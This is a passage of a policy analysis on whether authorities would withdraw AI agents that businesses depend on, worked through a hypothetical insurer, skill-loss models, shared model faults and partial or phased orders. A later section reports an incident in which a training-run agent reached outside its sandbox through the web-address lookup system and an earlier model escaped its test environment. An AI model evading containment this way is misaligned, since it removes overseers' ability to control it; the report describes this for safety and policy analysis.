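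The cheaper option also assumes that ten days of practice a year is enough to keep the skill, and that other departments can spare 30 people for two months. Either assumption could be wrong. The insurer could test the first cheaply by comparing people who practise for five, ten and twenty days a year.

### Why firms may refuse to pay, and some replies

A firm that keeps staff it may never need has higher costs than its competitors every year. Its incentive to keep them is weaker still when others bear much of the loss from a withdrawal. If two thirds of the $18 million loss would fall on policyholders waiting for their money, the full-time reserve would save the insurer only $6 million. The reserve would then be worth its cost to the insurer only if the annual chance of a withdrawal exceeded 40%. At 20%, it would benefit the insurer and its customers taken together, but the insurer would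 be financially better off without it.

That is a good argument for a mandate, which would also impose the cost on every competitor. Financial law already makes firms pay for capacity they hope not to use. DORA (available on EUR-Lex) requires all but the smallest firms to maintain redundant computing capacity. Central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, must also have a second site with adequate staff. A rule requiring reserve staff for certain AI-run services would extend this principle from machines to people, though people cost more to keep ready.

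A mandate would need to require drills with measured results, or firms could comply on paper without having a fallback that works. It would also need to avoid exemptions like the Pentagon's for units with "no viable alternative", which could reward firms for having no fallback. A regulator could instead limit how much of a critical service a firm may automate until the firm demonstrates that its fallback can provide a minimum level of coverage.

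Firms could also share a reserve. Ten insurers like the one in the example could jointly employ 30 trained people for $240,000 a year per insurer. If one insurer lost its agents, all 30 could help it, provided they knew its policies and could access its systems. The consultants who repaired the Finnish firm's accounts played a similar role. But if an authority withdrew a model that all ten insurers used, each would get only three people, and its coverage would rise from 20% to 23%. Shelby warns that many financial firms rely on the same few AI suppliers, so withdrawing a popular model would leave a shared reserve with the fewest people for each firm.

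Routine rotation seems the most promising of these replies because it is cheap and brings some benefit in ordinary years. Staff stay in practice by settling a sample of real claims by hand, and the insurer can check the AI by comparing their answers with the agents' decisions. The insurer should choose the sample at random and hide the agents' answers until the staff have finished. Otherwise, staff may get only the easy claims or copy the agents' decisions.

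Staff rotation cannot keep up with a service that handles far more work than people ever did. American Banker reports that Bank of America's virtual assistant, Erica, handles more than 58 million interactions a month. If only one in ten needed five minutes with a person, the bank would need about 3,500 full-time staff, each working 140 hours a month. At that scale, a bank could plan for people to handle urgent cases, such as blocked cards and suspected fraud, and let the rest wait.

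## Whether withdrawing business AI agents would cost too much to order

A regulator may decide against withdrawing a bank's AI agents if most customers would then have to wait. The argument that cost will deter authorities has four steps:

1. An authority orders a withdrawal when it expects the harm avoided to exceed the cost.
2. The cost depends on how much of the work the fallback can cover.
3. The fallback shrinks as firms give more work to agents, because staff leave, lose skill or never learn the job.
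4. Beyond some point the cost exceeds the harm, and the authority no longer gives an order that it would have given earlier.

The second step is almost true by definition. The evidence for the third is fairly good on staff numbers and workload but mixed on skill. There is much less evidence for the first and last steps, which are about how authorities decide.

### Who expects dependence to deter regulators

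An authority might decide not to order a withdrawal because it would do more harm than the fault. That would be the right decision at the time, even if firms could have avoided the problem by keeping more staff. But an authority might also decide against a withdrawal that would do more good than harm, because the disruption is certain and visible, unlike the harm from the fault.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, warns mainly of the second kind of mistake. Barnett expects "the most salient costs" of restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, although he thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh them. He rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and argues that it and the political influence of AI companies make each other worse.

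*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an accident analysis method to AI, lists the same reluctance among the ways people could lose control. People may see the need to take a system offline but refuse because it earns revenue, runs essential services or has powerful backers. Managers whose reputations depend on a project may also be slow to admit that it needs shutting down.

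Both works describe what could happen, and neither documents an authority that decided against a stop because of cost. Perez offers a rival explanation for inaction, based on incidents where a stop seemed feasible but nobody made one. Legal authority was mostly what was missing for informational, economic and social harms, while for physical harms and AI agents it was mostly the technical means. Two language models coded the incidents, so the classification is rough. But only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping, which suggests that many authorities would lack the legal power to order a stop even if they were willing to accept the cost.

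### An insurer with 5,000 claims a day

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI agents settle 5,000 claims a day, work once done by 200 people settling 25 each. The 40 remaining staff are out of practice and can settle only 15 each by hand, so they can cover 600 claims a day, or 12%. If an authority withdraws the agents for 60 working days, 264,000 claims go unsettled. With 100 practised staff settling 25 claims each, the insurer could cover 50% of the daily claims, and 150,000 would go unsettled over the same period.

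To compare this with the harm, suppose that each unsettled claim costs the insurer and its customers a combined $100. Suppose also that a fault makes the agents reject valid claims, and that leaving them on for the 60 days would do $20 million of harm.

| Staff when the order comes | Claims each by hand | Coverage | Unsettled claims | Cost of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, before any cuts | 25 | 100% | 0 | $0 |
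| 100, kept in practice | 25 | 50% | 150,000 | $15.0 million |
| 40, out of practice | 15 | 12% | 264,000 | $26.4 million |

An authority that followed the first step of the argument would order the withdrawal in the first two cases but not in the third. Its decision would change at about 33% coverage, which 67 practised staff could provide.

More generally, let h be the expected harm per claim if the agents stay on, and c the cost of leaving a claim unsettled. When agents handle all the claims, withdrawal is worthwhile if:

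h > c × (1 − coverage)

Here h is about $67 and c is $100. If h were above $100, withdrawal would be worthwhile even with nobody to do the work. So a bad enough fault would justify ordering a withdrawal however much a business depends on its agents.

The formula also shows a gap in the fourth step. The harm from a fault grows with deployment, just as the cost of withdrawal does. If agents settle a tenth of the claims and the insurer has cut a tenth of its staff, both are a tenth of what they would be if agents had replaced everyone, so the comparison between them doesn't change. The decision depends instead on whether the firm has lost the people who could replace the agents, however widely it uses them. Scale still matters somewhat, because staff can cover a small shortfall with overtime but not a large one.

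A fixed cost of $100 per claim is also too simple. The forty staff could settle the 600 most urgent claims each day, such as those from families whose homes have burned down, so the claims left waiting would be less urgent than average. But a claim that waits three months does more damage than one that waits three days. If the agents returned with 20% spare capacity, they would need 264 working days, more than a year, to clear the backlog. After a withdrawal of only ten days, they would need 44 working days. An authority that wants time to investigate can therefore order a short pause at a much lower cost.

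Re-examining the agents' past decisions adds to the work. Frimpong describes a Dutch tax authority algorithm that flagged childcare benefit applications as possible fraud from 2013 to 2019. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and by 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. If the insurer's agents had rejected 10% of a year's claims, its forty staff would need about 208 working days to re-examine them all, even if they handled no new claims. Each day of delay adds another 500 rejections to re-examine, which is a reason to withdraw the agents early.

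### When every insurer has to stop at once

The insurer could rebuild its fallback by hiring 160 people. Suppose 400 experienced claims handlers in the region would take such a job, and each could settle 25 claims a day after a short induction. If several identical insurers had to stop their AI agents at the same time, they would all be recruiting from the same 400 people.

| Insurers ordered to stop | Recruits for each | Claims settled daily by each | Coverage |
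|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 4,600 | 92% |
| 5 | 80 | 2,600 | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 1,600 | 32% |
| 40 | 10 | 850 | 17% |

One insurer can recover almost completely, but forty insurers can barely improve on the 12% they started with. Higher pay would bring a few people out of retirement, but it would mostly move recruits from one insurer to another, so the industry as a whole would settle few extra claims. Training is similarly limited because the forty people best able to teach newcomers must also deal with the urgent claims.

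The number of former staff available to rehire depends heavily on when the firms made their cuts. Forty insurers that had each dismissed 160 people would have put 6,400 former handlers on the job market, as many as they would need to hire back. Many of those people might return after a year, but after ten years most would have retired, changed careers or forgotten the work. Deep recent cuts can therefore be easier to reverse than smaller cuts made long ago.

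An order against AI agents in general would affect many industries besides insurance. Banks, hospitals and software companies would be recruiting in the same weeks, and customers could not switch to a rival whose agents still worked. Barnett describes an extreme version in which rival states that did not trust each other's monitoring of AI chips might switch the chips off as a last resort and let inspectors check. That would end the economic benefit of running even harmless models, and he expects it to make restraint much more costly.

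### How fast lost skill returns

If people relearn quickly, a withdrawal is expensive for only a few weeks. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model in which relearning is very slow. It has three main quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. H is human capability, D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, and K is the AI's capability. Capability changes over time as follows:

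dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the first part, people learn at a rate α, but only from the work they still do themselves, which is 1 − D. They learn faster when they already know something, and more slowly as they approach full capability. The small number ε, set at 0.01, allows someone who knows nothing to start learning. In the second part, people forget at a rate β, which increases with delegation.

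Delegation has its own equation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a speed set by γ, and they copy one another with a strength δ. If K is below 1, the starting point determines whether the system settles where people keep full capability and delegate nothing, or where they delegate everything and have no capability of their own.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation and the AI unavailable 5% of the time. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and under 0.05 at 0.95. The drop was steepest near K = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. They named the paper after a finding in ecology that extra food for prey can destabilise predator and prey populations.

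The paper also estimates K for real models by dividing their test scores by those of human experts. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By that measure, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. But exam questions and short programming problems are a poor guide to most jobs, and the paper treats these values as upper bounds.

The threshold comes from the model's assumptions. Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis and note that current evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the sudden collapse. The threshold also depends on where people start. The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated a tenth of their work. When the equations start from 0.95 with almost no delegation, human capability stays near 1 for every K below 1, so an AI capability of 0.85 is not dangerous in itself.

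Even the forgetting rates are uncertain. The paper takes them from studies of students, colonoscopy doctors, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots. For each study, it chooses the rate, β, that reproduces one measured decline. A curve with one adjustable number can pass through any single point, so the good fit doesn't test the model. With complete delegation, capability would halve in about 35 weeks at the colonoscopy rate but in 29 years at the pilots' rate. The colonoscopy rate comes from the Polish before-and-after study, but the later Norwegian trial found no significant loss. For pilots, the paper treats a 38% failure rate on one kind of task as a 38% loss of capability.

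The model's main test against data uses the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries, with internet access standing in for delegation. The model fits the 102 results closely with only three adjustable numbers. But schools and populations also changed over the two decades covered, as the paper acknowledges. None of the countries withdrew internet access, so the scores provide no evidence about recovery.

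The paper's recovery figures also conflict. Its supplement gives about 2,000 time units for going from no capability to half, and according to its discussion, a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice. Another part of the paper gives 28 to 78 units. Solving the equation with the paper's values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) and no delegation gives about 92 units. The figure of 2,000 appears to come from assuming that learning stays as slow as at the very start, whereas in the equation it speeds up as people learn. The range of 28 to 78 fits the equation if people start with about 1% of full capability.

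Recovery that takes 92 units is slow but hardly irreversible. At the simulation's forgetting rate of 0.03, people who delegated everything would take even longer, about 154 units, to lose 99% of their capability. The claim that people stay trapped in dependence also assumes that they can keep delegating. If an authority withdraws every AI, D falls to zero and capability rises from any starting point. How many weeks or years this takes depends on α, and the paper has no measurement of α from people who lost access to AI. Its call for randomised trials to measure the rate is sensible.

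Relearning would not solve the invented insurer's problem, because it has too few people. If its forty staff improved steadily from 15 claims a day each to 25 over the 60 days, 252,000 claims would still be unsettled, compared with 264,000 if they did not improve.

In the model, practice also helps less than the headline result suggests. With K at 0.9, having people do 20% of their work without AI raised final capability by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. Doing 40% without AI raised it to 0.53. If the model were right, the ten practice days a year costed earlier, about 4% of working time, would preserve very little capability. The forgetting rates are too uncertain to settle this, so a firm would need to measure them in its own staff.

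### When another model takes over, and when it can't

When an order covers only one supplier, the strongest reply to the deterrence argument is that the business can switch to another supplier's AI model. The Pentagon moved to rival models when it removed Claude. If the insurer had a second model approved and connected to its systems, coverage could return to nearly 100% within days, and the authority would have little reason not to order the withdrawal.

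This fails if both models share the fault. Two products sold under different names may run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre. One trick may bypass the safeguards of every leading model. Models trained on similar text may also misread the same clause of an insurance policy. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure or information, so counting them is of little use. Extra copies of a faulty system can also make it harder to stop.

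Even a few shared faults can make losing two models at once much more likely. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of being withdrawn in a given year. If the reasons are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. If one in five withdrawals results from a fault both models share, the chance is at least 1%, or four times as high.

The more alike two models are, the easier it is to replace one with the other, and the more likely they are to have the same fault. If an authority withdraws only one model, users may switch to another with the same fault and the harm will continue, but withdrawing them all removes the fallback that made the order affordable. Anthropic made a similar objection to the Fable 5 order.

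An insurer can test for this in advance by giving the second model 1,000 claims that the first decided wrongly. If the second also gets 600 of them wrong, it is a poor fallback for that fault, however good its average performance. Older software with fixed rules would probably make different mistakes.

Staff can also share the agents' fault. Frimpong argues that an AI system's categories and thresholds can remain in use as informal good practice after its removal. Staff who learned the job by reading the agents' decisions may keep rejecting the same valid claims by hand. The insurer should therefore include the same 1,000 claims in its staff drills.

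### Partial and gradual orders

An authority can usually stop only part of an automated service, as California did when it banned Waymo from freeways. If the insurer's agents were wrong only about injury claims, and these made up 500 of the 5,000 claims a day, the forty staff could handle all of them at 15 each. If injury claims were harder and each person managed only eight a day, the staff could still handle 64% of them. The other 4,500 claims would be unaffected in either case.

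A partial order works only if the fault has clear limits and the firm can divide the system. Anthropic could not divide Fable 5, and an insurer would have a similar problem if its agents decided for themselves which claims count as injuries.

An authority can also phase in a withdrawal. Suppose the insurer took 100 working days to rebuild its staff, so that human capacity rose evenly from 12% to 100%, and the authority reduced the agents' share at the same pace. No claim would go unsettled, but the faulty agents would decide 220,000 claims, with an expected harm of $67 each, or about $15 million in total. An immediate stop with the same hiring would leave 220,000 claims unsettled, at a cost of $22 million.

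Phasing therefore does less harm than stopping at once if the fault harms each claim less than a delay would, and more if the fault is worse than the delay. A gradual withdrawal is also unsuitable where one failure could be catastrophic, because the danger remains until the last agent stops. But abrupt stops can also be risky. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, which operators must close down in a set order because a sudden shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. AI agents in the middle of thousands of payments might need a similar procedure.

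### What OpenAI stopped in September 2026

A developer can also stop work on its newest models while customers carry on with older ones. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI paused training after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September 2026. The agent had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found that the system for looking up website addresses could still reach outside, and used it to send questions to another company's chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

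OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further, and that it would not resume training the model involved. This was its second pause in development in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the earlier one in August, after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment.

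The cost of such a pause depends on which activity stops.

| What the developer stops | Who loses by it |
|---|---|
| Training and testing new models | The developer, and customers waiting for something better |
| Tool use by its newest models | Customers whose agents run on those models, if it has released them |
| Tool use by all its models | Every customer that uses its agents |
| All use of all its models | Every customer |

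OpenAI's pause clearly included the first row, but the phrase "our most capable models" does not make clear how much of the second it covered. Pausing an unreleased model delays the developer and may end its lead over competitors. Insurers have never used such a model, so they have not dismissed claims handlers because of it. The pause therefore shows that a company will accept delays to its own development, but it is weak evidence that the company, or a regulator, would switch off agents that thousands of businesses rely on.

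Barnett relies on the same distinction to limit the burden of restraint. Under the regime he describes, governments would prohibit training above a set amount of computing power but let people keep using existing models, provided these were not catastrophically dangerous. Businesses would keep their agents and lose only future improvements. This answers the deterrence argument if the danger lies in the next generation of models, but not if the fault is in models already in use.

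Stopping deployed agents from using tools is a possible compromise between withdrawing them and leaving them fully in service. Without tools, a model can still read a claim and recommend a decision, but it cannot look up the policy or make the payment. If the recommendations allowed each of the insurer's forty staff to settle 60 claims a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, the staff could cover 48% of the work instead of 12%. They would have to check the recommendations properly, though, or the fault would still affect their decisions.

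### Costly orders that governments have given

Governments sometimes order a stop even when they know that the fallback is poor. On 11 September 2001, the United States grounded all civil aircraft and kept its airspace closed for about two days, although trains and cars could not have carried most of the passengers. In May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for a planned six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension in June because the government had not justified such a broad order, but the government issued a new one in July and kept it until October. Neither case involved automation, but both show that a large and obvious cost does not always prevent a withdrawal.

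In each case, the harm was sudden, visible and easy to attribute. Perez finds that courts and agencies can stop a system once its harm is visible. He thinks they are much weaker against small harms that add up, and against disasters that unfold too fast for officials to gather evidence. If an insurer's agents wrongly reject 2% of claims, the harm adds up, but each affected customer sees only one disappointing letter. Withdrawing the agents would leave thousands of people waiting in the same week. The cost of withdrawal seems most likely to deter an authority in cases like this.

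Officials can also face political consequences for failing to act. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal, in which harm had built up one family at a time. Public opinion may not always favour keeping the agents. Barnett expects many people to support AI for its benefits, but he notes that job losses could weaken that support. The 160 handlers the insurer dismissed would have good reason to welcome an order that made it rehire them.
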